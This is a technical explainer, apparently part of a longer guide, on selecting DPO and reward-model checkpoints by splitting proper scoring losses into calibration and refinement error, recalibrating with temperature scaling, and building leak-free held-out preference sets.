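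In other fields, the uncertainty term can make Brier scores misleading to compare because it depends on the base rate. Yates gives the example of two diagnosticians with mean Brier scores of 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first one's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's. Always forecasting those base rates would have scored 0.09 and 0.2475, so the first diagnostician did worse than a constant forecast and the second did better. Preference data avoids this problem because its base rate is always one half.

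In Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, calibration error is the score of the original forecasts minus the score after replacing each f with its C. Berta and colleagues prove that no other transformation of f has a lower expected loss. Refinement error is therefore the lowest expected loss achievable by transforming the model's probabilities without looking at the responses again.

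### What no relabelling can recover

Some of the refinement error comes from the judges and some from the model. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) separates the two. Suppose that A wins 90% of the time in half of all pairs and 10% of the time in the other half, and that the text of the responses shows which kind of pair is which. A model that predicts 0.5 for every pair is perfectly calibrated, since A wins half the time overall, but it uses none of the information in the text. This lost information (the "grouping" term) adds 0.16 to the Brier score, and the remaining 0.09 comes from randomness that even the best predictor using the text couldn't remove. For log loss, the two parts are 0.368 and 0.325.

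A DPO policy also gives the constant forecast of 0.5 before its first update. Choosing a checkpoint by calibration error alone would therefore favour the untrained model or, among the five saved checkpoints, the first, which has the lowest accuracy.

The irreducible part of refinement error depends on the pairs and the judges, so it is the same for every checkpoint tested on the same kind of data. Any drop in refinement error between checkpoints therefore comes entirely from the model's scores carrying more information about which response wins. Differences in refinement error are easier to interpret than its absolute level, which could be high because the model is poor or because the judges often disagree.

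Two held-out pairs almost never have exactly the same margin, so estimating these quantities by grouping pairs with identical forecasts would leave one pair in each group. Every C would then be 0 or 1, and every checkpoint would appear to have zero refinement error. Forecasters often sort the probabilities into bins instead, but Siegert points out that averaging the forecasts within each bin changes them, so the parts no longer add up to the original score. A method with few free parameters, such as temperature scaling, avoids estimating every C as 0 or 1, but it assumes a simple pattern of miscalibration.

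### What each choice gets right and wrong

Splitting the five checkpoints' scores shows why the two proper scores disagree.

| Checkpoint | Log loss: calibration error | Log loss: refinement error | Brier: calibration error | Brier: refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.641 | 0.0001 | 0.2244 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.593 | 0.0064 | 0.2016 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.573 | 0.0121 | 0.1924 |
| 4 | 0.337 | 0.562 | 0.0484 | 0.1875 |
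| 5 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.0676 | 0.1971 |

Between checkpoints 2 and 3, refinement error in log loss falls by 0.020 but calibration error rises by 0.022, so log loss increases overall, which favors stopping at checkpoint 2. In the Brier score, refinement error falls by 0.0092 and calibration error rises by 0.0057, so the score improves overall, which favors continuing to checkpoint 3. Under both scores, checkpoint 3 ranks the pairs better but gives less accurate probabilities, and the two scores weight these changes differently.

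Checkpoint 2, which has the best log loss, is the right choice for someone who will use the model's probabilities without adjustment and who cares about the high thresholds that log loss emphasises. But it ranks responses less accurately than checkpoint 4, picking the better response in 720 of 1,000 held-out pairs, compared with 750 for checkpoint 4. Checkpoint 2 also leads checkpoint 3 by only 0.002 in log loss, which a different sample of pairs could easily reverse.

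The checkpoint chosen by the Brier score is also a compromise. It ranks somewhat better but has a larger gap between stated and actual frequencies. Berta and colleagues observe that the Brier score reacts less than log loss to sharp changes in calibration error. From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, for example, the calibration part of the Brier score quadruples, while that of log loss grows more than eightfold. The Brier score still rules out checkpoint 4 by a clear margin.

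Accuracy and refinement error both choose checkpoint 4, which is the best of the five at telling winners from losers. Without rescaling, though, its probabilities are badly overconfident, and its log loss is 0.899, well above the untrained policy's 0.693. Multiplying all its margins by 0.316 would lower the stated probability from 0.97 to 0.75, matching the accuracy, and would lower the log loss to 0.562. No rescaling would bring the log loss of any of the other four that low.

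This correction makes a reward model's scores usable as probabilities without changing the order of the responses. For a DPO policy, it corrects the predicted preference probabilities but doesn't change the text the policy writes. Refinement error is therefore a reason to prefer checkpoint 4 for judging existing responses, which is a weaker reason to choose it than evidence that it writes better responses would be.

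Mean margin is highest at checkpoint 5, so that checkpoint would be selected, even though it has the worst log loss and Brier score of the five and is less accurate than checkpoints 3 and 4. Checkpoint 5 is best only in how far it separates the two responses. Mean margin also doesn't show when training has gone too far. If further training raised the stated probability to 0.9999 while accuracy dropped to 65%, the mean margin would rise again, from 2.11 to 2.76.

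In Bröcker's work, one forecaster is "sufficient" for another if adding random noise to the first one's forecasts can reproduce the second one's track record. Checkpoint 4 is better informed than checkpoint 2 in this sense. If we reverse checkpoint 4's pick at random on 6% of pairs and state 0.80 for each resulting pick, the picks are right 72% of the time, and the expected score equals checkpoint 2's under any rule. Adding noise to checkpoint 2 cannot reproduce checkpoint 4. If both were calibrated, every strictly proper score would rank checkpoint 4 higher, but on the original probabilities both log loss and the Brier score rank it lower. Bröcker notes that this can happen whenever forecasts are unreliable, because a lack of calibration in one can outweigh a lack of information in the other.

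### When accuracy and refinement disagree

Accuracy and refinement error select the same checkpoint in this example because each checkpoint has only one confidence level, which makes refinement error a function of accuracy. They can select different checkpoints when confidence levels vary within a checkpoint.

A calibrated model with 0.95 confidence on half the pairs and 0.55 on the other half is right 75% of the time, and its refinement error in log loss is 0.443. A second calibrated model with 0.76 confidence on every pair is right 76% of the time, so it wins on accuracy, but its refinement error is higher, at 0.551. The first model is more informative because it identifies which comparisons are easy. It is much better for someone who wants to send doubtful cases to a human judge, while the second is better for someone who only needs a winner for every pair.

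### Why margins keep growing

The cause of the pattern in the example, with confidence running ahead of accuracy, is well understood for a linear model trained with the logistic loss, which Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) study in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. A linear reward model fits their set-up exactly. It scores a response by taking a weighted sum of its numerical features, with weights w. If x is the difference between the preferred response's features and the rejected one's, the margin is w · x and the loss is log(1 + exp(−w · x)).

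The training pairs are separable if some choice of weights gives every pair a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite weights minimize it. Soudry and colleagues prove that, with a small enough step size, gradient descent drives the training loss to zero and every training margin to infinity.

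They also describe how this happens. After t steps, the weights are approximately

w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder,

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded. The direction of w therefore settles towards that of ŵ, which is the direction that leaves the closest training pairs the most room. Meanwhile the length of w keeps growing. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, the optimiser spends its late training time "increasing the norm while slowly rotating the direction".

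The length and direction of w correspond closely to the two parts of a proper score, calibration and refinement. Changing only the length multiplies every margin by the same positive constant, which affects calibration but leaves the ranking of every pair and the refinement error unchanged. Refinement error can therefore change only when the direction changes.

For example, ŵ might give a training pair a margin of 1 and rank a held-out pair wrongly, with a margin of −0.5. Ignoring the remainder, after 1,000 steps the training pair's loss is about 0.001 and the held-out pair's is about 3.5. After a million steps, the training loss has fallen by only about 0.001, to about 0.000001, while the held-out loss has doubled to 6.9.

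In the five-checkpoint example, log loss rises whenever extra confidence adds more to it than extra accuracy removes. If the model had kept its stated probability at 0.80 while its accuracy rose from 72% to 74%, its log loss would have fallen from 0.611 to 0.584. Raising the stated probability to 0.85 adds 0.030, slightly more than that reduction. From checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4, one more percentage point of accuracy lowers log loss by 0.017, while the extra confidence raises it by 0.303.

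The direction converges slowly, at a rate of about 1/log t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues therefore think it can be worth continuing to train after the training error reaches zero, even while validation loss is rising. But the limiting direction may not be good for preference data, because only the training pairs with the smallest margins determine it. When some labels are wrong, those pairs are likely to include many of the mislabelled ones, so a late fall in held-out accuracy, like the one at checkpoint 5, would be unsurprising.

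The theorem is an imperfect model of preference fine-tuning. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to linear networks of any depth, but language models are not linear. Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which are standard for language models, can lead to a different direction. A preference run also lasts only a few epochs, usually with a falling learning rate, so it never gets close to the limit the theorem describes. If the data contains the same comparison twice with opposite outcomes, the separation that the theorem assumes is impossible.

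Even when the full theorem doesn't apply, there is pressure towards larger margins whenever a model ranks nearly all its training pairs correctly and the loss keeps falling as margins grow. IPO removes that pressure by using a squared loss with a fixed target for each margin.

### The same split in image classifiers and pretraining

Deep-learning researchers first met this problem in image recognition. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 250, the test error and test log loss both fell immediately. Log loss then rose for the rest of the run, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network was learning "better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

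Their explanation matched the theory of separable data. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident. They found a similar split when they varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty well past the level that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim that model size or weak regularisation had caused the miscalibration, since their evidence was correlational.

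Those networks are now old, and Berta and colleagues point out that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often well calibrated. A model trained on each example only once has little chance to become overconfident about it. Fine-tuning usually makes several passes over a small dataset, so overconfidence tends to return.

Repeated data has a related effect in language-model pretraining. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a conventional one-billion-parameter model for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion distinct tokens. Its validation loss eventually rose, but its results on multiple-choice tests kept improving. These tests compare the probabilities of several answers, much as a preference margin compares two responses. As the model overfitted, both the right and the wrong answers became less likely, but the wrong ones did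 so faster, so the gap between them kept widening.

This is weaker evidence about preference training than it looks. The loss that rose was the ordinary next-token loss, which measures the absolute probability of a text, whereas the log loss on a held-out pair depends only on the difference between the scores of its two responses. A widening average gap also doesn't prove that ranking has improved, for the same reason that a rising mean margin doesn't. The rising test results are stronger evidence.

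Calibration can also worsen while log loss is still improving. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) describes an optimisation in which log loss fell throughout 80 epochs, but expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, started rising after epoch 30. By the end, log loss was 15% lower than at epoch 30 and calibration error was 8% higher. The paper treats this as a fundamental conflict between the two objectives, but the decomposition suggests that refinement may just have improved by more than calibration deteriorated. The same thing happens between checkpoints 1 and 2 in the example, where log loss improves by 0.030 although calibration error rises from almost zero to 0.018.

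### Two minima in one run

Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on the ten-category dataset CIFAR-10 and estimated the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, on validation images after each epoch. Calibration error reached its minimum first, then total loss, then refinement error, so neither part was at its minimum when total loss was lowest. They saw separate minima in other kinds of model too, although the learning-rate schedule and the strength of regularisation affected how calibration error behaved.

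To show that this isn't specific to deep networks, they mathematically analysed a linear classifier with two equally common classes. The features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with opposite centres and the same spread. This model suits preference pairs because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of every feature difference.

Two numbers describe such a classifier. Its "expertise level" depends only on the direction of the weights and determines both the accuracy and the refinement error. Its "confidence level" is the length of the weights, measured so that it equals the standard deviation of the margins within a class. The classifier is perfectly calibrated when the two levels are equal, but training does not force them to be equal.

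In terms of held-out margins, the expertise level is twice the mean margin divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the margins have a mean of 0.91 and a standard deviation of 1.35. The expertise level is also 1.35, so the model is calibrated, and it ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If training doubles every margin, the mean becomes 1.82 and the standard deviation 2.70. The expertise level and accuracy don't change, but the confidence level is twice what it should be. Halving the margins would remove all the calibration error. Berta and colleagues prove that, in this model, multiplying the margins by a single constant can always do this, provided the classifier does better than chance. If real margins don't follow a bell curve, one constant may leave some error.

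They then asked where the two minima fall when logistic regression learns the weights from data. They varied a penalty on large weights instead of following training over time, reasoning that relaxing the penalty lets the weights grow. The theory covers datasets where the numbers of examples and features are both very large and in a fixed ratio. In one case, with half as many features as examples and a best achievable error of 10%, the minima fell at clearly different penalties. Choosing the penalty by refinement error and then correcting the calibration gave a log loss 2% lower than choosing it by the raw loss. The theoretical curves closely matched simulations with 2,000 examples.

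Across the other cases they tried, the gain reached 25% where the two minima were far apart. Which minimum came first depended on how the useful information was spread over the features. When most features were about equally informative, calibration error nearly always reached its minimum first as the penalty weakened. The five-checkpoint example has the same order, and Berta and colleagues also see it in computer vision. When the minima come in this order, stopping at the lowest loss is too early for the best ranking.

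When only a few features carried most of the information, refinement error reached its minimum first. The weights are still too small then, so the model is underconfident, and further training improves its calibration but worsens its ranking. In this case, a developer who waits for the lowest log loss would stop too late. So the theory doesn't support always training past the minimum validation loss. Either refinement error or calibration error could reach its minimum first in a given run, and the raw loss curve alone can't show which.

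*On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) reaches a compatible result by comparing two ways to set a classifier's regularisation, by error rate and by loss. Choosing it by error rate and then applying temperature scaling gave the lowest test error, with a calibration error of around 0.1%. Temperature scaling made the classifier chosen by loss about equally well calibrated, so choosing by loss had reduced accuracy in exchange for better calibration, which temperature scaling could provide afterwards by fitting one constant.

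## Recalibrating each checkpoint before comparing it

If one constant can correct a model's overconfidence after training, there is little reason to reject a checkpoint for being overconfident. Berta and colleagues therefore propose correcting every checkpoint before comparing their losses. This needs only the held-out margins, with no extra training or new data.

### The procedure

1. At each checkpoint, save the margin m of every held-out pair. The averages that training tools log are not enough.
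2. Find the constant k that minimises the mean of log(1 + exp(−km)). This is the log loss the checkpoint would have if it stated σ(km) instead of σ(m).
3. Record the minimum, which is the checkpoint's recalibrated log loss.
4. Keep the checkpoint where the recalibrated log loss is lowest, and keep its k too if anyone will use the probabilities.

Step 2 is temperature scaling. Most papers divide by a temperature T instead of multiplying by k, so T = 1/k. An overconfident checkpoint has k below 1, and an underconfident one has k above 1.

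Finding k is easy because the loss is convex in k. Its slope, minus the mean of m / (1 + exp(km)), never falls as k grows, so it crosses zero at most once. Bisection starts from one value of k with a negative slope and one with a positive slope, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. For the four toy margins used earlier (2, 1, 0.2 and −0.5), the slope is −0.07 at k = 1 and +0.03 at k = 2. It is still slightly negative at 1.5, so the crossing lies between 1.5 and 2, and a few more steps give 1.56. Moving from k = 1 to k = 1.56 lowers the log loss from 0.503 to 0.485. Berta and colleagues run 30 such steps on the logarithm of k, which gives far more precision than any held-out set supports.

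The slope of the loss at k = 0 is minus half the mean margin, so if the mean margin is negative, no positive k beats a constant forecast of 0.5. In that case, either the checkpoint has learned nothing useful or someone has swapped the two columns of the data. If every margin is positive, the loss keeps falling as k grows and has no minimum. Berta and colleagues guard against this by mixing the uniform forecast into the rescaled probabilities with a weight of 1/(n + 1) for n examples.

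Recalibrating a yes-or-no classifier often adds an intercept b, giving σ(km + b). Berta and colleagues note that the intercept is needed when the data is unbalanced or off-centre. Preference pairs don't need an intercept because the order of the responses is arbitrary. An intercept that favours the first response lowers the loss when the winner comes first and raises it when the same pair appears in the other order. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over both orders is never lower than with b = 0.

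Fitting an intercept b anyway can make the loss useless for comparing checkpoints. If the data file always lists the preferred response first, a large b is enough to predict every row correctly, so the fit pushes b towards infinity and every checkpoint gets a loss of zero.

### Why the minimum estimates refinement error

The minimised loss approximates refinement error, which is the lowest expected loss that any remapping of the model's probabilities could achieve. Searching over every remapping would overfit a finite held-out set, so Berta and colleagues search a small family of them. Temperature scaling is the smallest useful family.

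*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that temperature scaling leaves refinement error unchanged, so any expected gain in log loss comes entirely from lower calibration error. The expected log loss after recalibration is therefore the refinement error plus the calibration error that a single temperature can't remove. This leftover calibration error makes the recalibrated loss overestimate refinement error, but it affects the choice of checkpoint only if it varies between checkpoints.

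### A shortcut for normally distributed margins

When the margins follow a bell curve, k has a simple formula. Suppose the held-out margins have mean μ and variance s². Let d be the score of response A minus the score of response B. If A wins, d is the margin, so it is normal with mean μ. If B wins, d is minus the margin, so it is normal with mean −μ and the same variance. A and B are equally likely to win, so by Bayes' rule the log-odds that A wins are the log of the ratio of the two densities at d:

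[(d + μ)² − (d − μ)²] / (2s²) = 2μd / s².

The model's own log-odds are d. These match the log-odds implied by the distribution of margins only if s² = 2μ, so a calibrated model's margins have a variance equal to twice their mean. Otherwise, the correction is to multiply d by k = 2μ / s².

If the margins are normally distributed with mean μ = 2 and standard deviation s = 4, the accuracy is the chance that a margin is positive, which is 0.69. The variance is 16, but a calibrated model with the same mean would have a variance of 4, so k = 4/16 = 0.25. Multiplying the margins by k gives them a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, as calibration requires. For a pair with an original margin of 2, the predicted probability falls from 0.88 to 0.62. Before rescaling, the log loss is 0.93, which is worse than the untrained policy's 0.693. Rescaling lowers it to 0.58.

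Under this model, the ratio μ/s determines both accuracy and recalibrated log loss, so with unlimited data the same checkpoint would always score best on both. When the best checkpoints differ in practice, the cause is either sampling noise or margins that aren't normally distributed.

The formula comes from speaker recognition, where a system decides whether two recordings contain the same voice. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) fitted it on about 427,000 comparisons and evaluated it on ten million, under 25 combinations of recording length. The formula's average loss was 0.375, against 0.376 for a standard logistic regression fit, on a scale where an uninformative system scores 1. But they don't recommend it as a general method, because it is likely to fail when the scores aren't normally distributed.

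Preference margins may well not follow a bell curve. In the five-checkpoint example, they don't, because each checkpoint has a single confidence level, and the formula gives checkpoint 4 a k of 0.38 instead of the correct 0.32. In DPO, a few long responses with very large margins would inflate s² and make k too small. Bisection is fast enough that the selection itself doesn't require the formula. The formula is more useful as a rough check on someone else's run when they report only the mean and spread of the margins.

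### Changing beta in the formula

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes DPO's beta as the coefficient that maps log ratios to units of reward. A change of units shouldn't affect which policy looks better, but with the raw statistics it does. The table shows one fixed policy, with the margins from the example above at a beta of 0.1, when only the beta in the evaluation formula changes.

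| Beta in the formula | Mean margin | Raw log loss | Raw Brier score | Accuracy | k | Recalibrated log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.582 | 0.199 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.582 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.642 | 0.212 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.582 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.929 | 0.242 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.582 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.654 | 0.270 | 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.582 |

The last column is constant because the fit depends only on the product of k and beta. If beta doubles, the best k halves, and the rescaled margins stay the same.

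This applies to a fixed policy. Policies trained with different betas are different models, so their recalibrated losses can differ, but the difference then reflects how well each policy separates winners from losers, not the units of its margins. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares runs over a grid of learning rates and betas. Because raw losses may not be comparable across betas, it also ranks the runs separately within each beta. For the largest model (14 billion parameters), the correlation between low validation loss and good benchmark results rises from 0.05 over the full grid to 0.67 within betas. For the smallest (0.6 billion), it falls from −0.48 to −0.67, so the units of the loss can't be the whole problem. Ranking within betas also discards any real difference between betas, which a recalibrated loss would keep.

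### Selection experiments on images and tables

Berta and colleagues first tested the rule on image recognition. They trained ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet on three datasets, ten times each, for 300 epochs per run, holding out 10% of the training images. They then picked the best epoch by each of four validation statistics and applied temperature scaling to every chosen model before testing it, so the results differ only in how the epoch was chosen. The table gives the average test log loss.

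| Network and dataset | Chosen by log loss | By Brier score | By accuracy | By recalibrated log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
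| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

On CIFAR-100, the recalibrated loss gives a clear improvement of about 3% over the raw loss. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, there is almost no difference. The gain doesn't always come with higher accuracy. ResNet-18 classified 73.0% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly when its checkpoint was chosen by recalibrated loss, and 73.2% when it was chosen by raw loss. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1%, but choosing by the Brier score achieved the same without fitting anything.

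The second test used 196 tabular datasets, each with 1,000 to 100,000 rows, and three kinds of model, boosted decision trees and two neural networks. For each of five random splits, Berta and colleagues tried 30 hyperparameter settings and used the validation statistic to choose both the setting and the stopping point. Their main results cover the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 rows. On most of these, choosing by recalibrated loss gave a lower test loss than choosing by raw loss. Choosing by accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling. With default settings, training stopped earliest on average when judged by raw log loss and later when judged by the Brier score. Accuracy was among the statistics that stopped training late. Rescaling moved the stopping point later for both log loss and the Brier score.

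The results were noisy on smaller datasets. The advantage became apparent at roughly 10,000 rows, with about 1,600 validation examples. Developers with a few hundred held-out preference pairs are well below that, although the threshold for their data could be different.

### Post-hoc reversal

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024) had already reported in *Post-Hoc Reversal* that corrections applied after training can change which model is best. They call it "post-hoc reversal" when one model is worse than another before a correction but better after it. They studied three corrections: temperature scaling, averaging the weights of successive checkpoints, and combining the predictions of several runs.

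The effect depended heavily on label noise. One of their datasets consists of CIFAR-10 images labelled by human annotators, in versions with different error rates. They compared choosing the epoch by raw loss with choosing it by the loss after weight averaging and temperature scaling. With clean labels, the choice made almost no difference, and the final test losses were 0.269 and 0.270. With about 17% of the labels wrong, choosing by the loss after averaging and scaling gave 0.907, against 0.968 for raw loss. With about 40% wrong, it gave 1.443 against 1.483. Preference labels are noisy too, so this is encouraging for deciding when to stop preference fine-tuning.

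The most extreme case was a set of satellite photographs, where selecting by raw loss gave epoch 2 and selecting by corrected loss gave epoch 50, the last one. Before correction, individual models from epoch 50 had a higher average test loss than those from epoch 2, at 2.83 against 1.58. After all three corrections, the epoch 50 models had the lower loss, at 1.305 against 1.494.

Ranjan and colleagues also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on 8,850 chat conversations for six epochs. Between epochs 1 and 2, the uncorrected model got worse at predicting held-out text while the corrected one improved. With weight averaging and temperature scaling, choosing a checkpoint by the corrected statistic gave a next-token error rate of 29.7%, compared with 30.8% when choosing by the raw statistic. The model chosen by the corrected statistic scored 47.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general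 knowledge, and the uncorrected model scored 46.6%.

This supports recalibrated log loss less than it first appears to. Temperature scaling can't change which token or class a model ranks first, so any improvement in error rate must come from averaging the weights, combining runs, or using the later epochs that those corrections make usable. The conversations were also examples to imitate, not preference pairs. The evidence for temperature scaling alone is that it made the loss curves track the error curves again, and that the best temperature kept rising during training on the noisiest labels.

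In other settings, recalibrating first brings little benefit. Ranjan and colleagues found that the two ways of choosing agree when the uncorrected model improves throughout training, as it tends to with clean labels, strong regularisation or plenty of data. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) reports that temperature scaling added no significant benefit after the researchers stopped training an ensemble where its combined loss was lowest. The experiment did not use a recalibrated loss to choose the stopping point, but it suggests that a well-stopped ensemble may have little calibration error left to remove.

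### What one constant misses

A single k can't fix a checkpoint that is overconfident about large margins and underconfident about small ones. The remaining calibration error counts against the checkpoint as if it were poor ranking. Isotonic regression, which fits the best increasing function from margins to probabilities, can correct such patterns, but it overfits much more easily. If the pairs with the largest margins all happen to go the right way, isotonic regression gives them a probability of exactly 1, and one later exception makes the log loss infinite. Even with smoothing to prevent this, it did considerably worse than temperature scaling in Berta and colleagues' tabular benchmark.

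Miscalibration can also vary between types of prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that the same reward score may mean different things for a coding question and for creative writing. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fits a separate temperature to each type of question. One type needed a temperature about four times higher than the model was using, while another needed a lower one.

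Suppose a checkpoint assigns a probability of 0.80 to its choice in every pair, but is right on 90% of coding pairs and 60% of creative ones, in equal numbers. Correcting all pairs with one constant brings the probability to 0.75, for a log loss of 0.562. Using a separate constant for each type brings the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.60, for a log loss of 0.499. The second loss is below the checkpoint's refinement error because the correction uses the prompt type, which can't be inferred from the margins alone. Anyone who will know the prompt type when using the model can fairly count that gain, but comparing one checkpoint with separate constants against another with a single constant would be unfair.

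Fitting k and scoring the result on the same pairs makes the loss slightly too low. By standard large-sample theory, the bias with one fitted constant and n pairs is roughly 1/n, or 0.001 for 1,000 pairs. It is about the same for every checkpoint, so most of it cancels in a comparison. Berta and colleagues tried fitting k on four fifths of the validation data and scoring it on the rest, in rotation, and found that this worked no better than using all the data for both. Reporting the loss itself, however, requires pairs that were not used to fit k or choose the checkpoint.

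### The state of the evidence in preference training

Nobody appears to have published a test of this selection rule on reward models or DPO policies. The case for using it there rests on the theory and on results from other kinds of training.

In the nearest experiment, *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained 60 small reward models, using five training objectives and several ways of softening the preference labels. Softer labels shrink the margins, in some cases by more than 20%, so raw losses would partly measure the shrinkage. To correct for this, they fitted one temperature per model on 11,026 pairs, then scored the recalibrated model on 11,535 other pairs with different prompts. Among models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the recalibrated log losses ranged only from 0.513 to 0.515, and accuracies from 73.5% to 73.6%. Two of the other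 objectives did worse, with losses of about 0.53 and accuracies of about 72.5%. Recalibration thus allowed a fair comparison of reward models whose margins differ in scale. But each model trained for a single epoch, and the experiment compared finished models, not checkpoints from one run.

Some reward models may need hardly any correction. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plots accuracy against score difference and shows that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry curve very closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. For models like these, k would be close to 1, and the raw and recalibrated losses would nearly always be lowest at the same checkpoint.

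## Building the held-out set and telling a gain from noise

Recalibration removes one source of misleading differences between checkpoints. Two others come from the held-out pairs. Some pairs may overlap with the training data, which favours later checkpoints, and a held-out set of ordinary size gives only rough estimates of small differences.

### Splitting by prompt

Preference datasets often contain several pairs for the same prompt. If a judge ranks four responses, the ranking yields six pairs, and each response appears in three of them. Suppose a developer holds out a random 10% of pairs. Each held-out pair shares a response with four of the other five pairs for its prompt, and the chance that all four are also held out is 1 in 10,000. Nearly every held-out pair therefore contains a response from the training data, and the model can rank it partly from memory. The model memorizes more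 of the training responses with each epoch, so this leak inflates held-out scores most at late checkpoints, where the held-out set is supposed to reveal overfitting.

The remedy is to assign each prompt and all its pairs to one side of the split. Lin and colleagues evaluated their reward models on 22,561 pairs whose prompts appear in neither the training nor the validation data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected judgments from 87 people on answers to their own ChatGPT queries. It goes further by splitting the data by participant, so the test measures how well the model predicts the judgments of people who are not in the training data.

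The same prompt can also recur with small changes. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) standardises characters, capitals and spaces before looking for duplicates, but leaves the text that the model reads unchanged. *RMGAP* (2026) also strips punctuation, then converts each prompt into a vector with an embedding model and keeps one prompt from each group whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70. A check that needs less compute looks for shared runs of 13 consecutive words. *BiasReducer* (2026) used this check and prompt matching to compare 77,004 preference pairs with its evaluation benchmarks, and removed 13% of the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) inspected the samples that the check had flagged and found that about 23% were false alarms. A developer splitting a single dataset can avoid deleting anything by putting each group of similar prompts on the same side of the split.

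*Multi-Head ProbeRM* also discards duplicate pairs with conflicting labels. This is sensible for training data, but in a held-out set it removes some pairs on which people disagree, so scores look better than they would on fresh judgments.

### Ties and second judgments

Judges often see little difference between two responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they rated the responses "about the same" in 148 of the 821 usable judgments. Developers commonly drop such pairs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for example, drops pairs whose responses have equal scores. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair on a scale from −3 to 3, averaged the three that agreed most and rounded the result. They released the pairs that rounded to zero but did not train reward models on them.

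Accuracy can't score a tied pair, because neither ranking is right. Log loss and the Brier score can count a tie as half a win for each response. The log loss on a tied pair is then the average of its values for the two outcomes, a special case of the loss that Lin and colleagues use to train on graded preferences. It is lowest at a margin of 0, where it equals 0.693, and reaches 1.55 at a margin of 3 in either direction. Keeping ties therefore penalises a checkpoint for large margins between responses that judges can't separate. Scores with and without ties are not comparable, because each tie adds at least 0.693 to the total log loss.

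For comparing checkpoints by a mean score, a developer with money for more judgments does better to buy new pairs than second opinions on old ones. With N pairs and K judgments of each, the variance of the mean is (b + w/K)/N, where b is the variance between pairs and w the variance between judgments of the same pair. On a fixed budget of NK judgments this equals (Kb + w)/(NK), which is smallest when K is 1. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found in practice that rating n documents once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports the opposite in simulations based on seven datasets, where as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible. The best division of the budget depends on the quantity being estimated,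 and the algebra above covers only the mean of a per-judgment score.

Second judgments on a few hundred pairs are still worth paying for, because they show how much people disagree, and single judgments can't.

### How often judges agree

*DSArena* (2026) tested three current AI judges on 500 comparisons between data-analysis reports, each of which a person had already voted on. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the person 66.2% of the time, MiMo V2.6 Pro 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 67.2%. Some of the disagreement was systematic. People chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the AI judges.

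People don't agree with one another much more often than they agree with automated judgments. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations, spending over an hour on average per comparison. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% agreement, both between two people and between people and its automatic labels, but its check covered only 5% of 1,331 pairs, so the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

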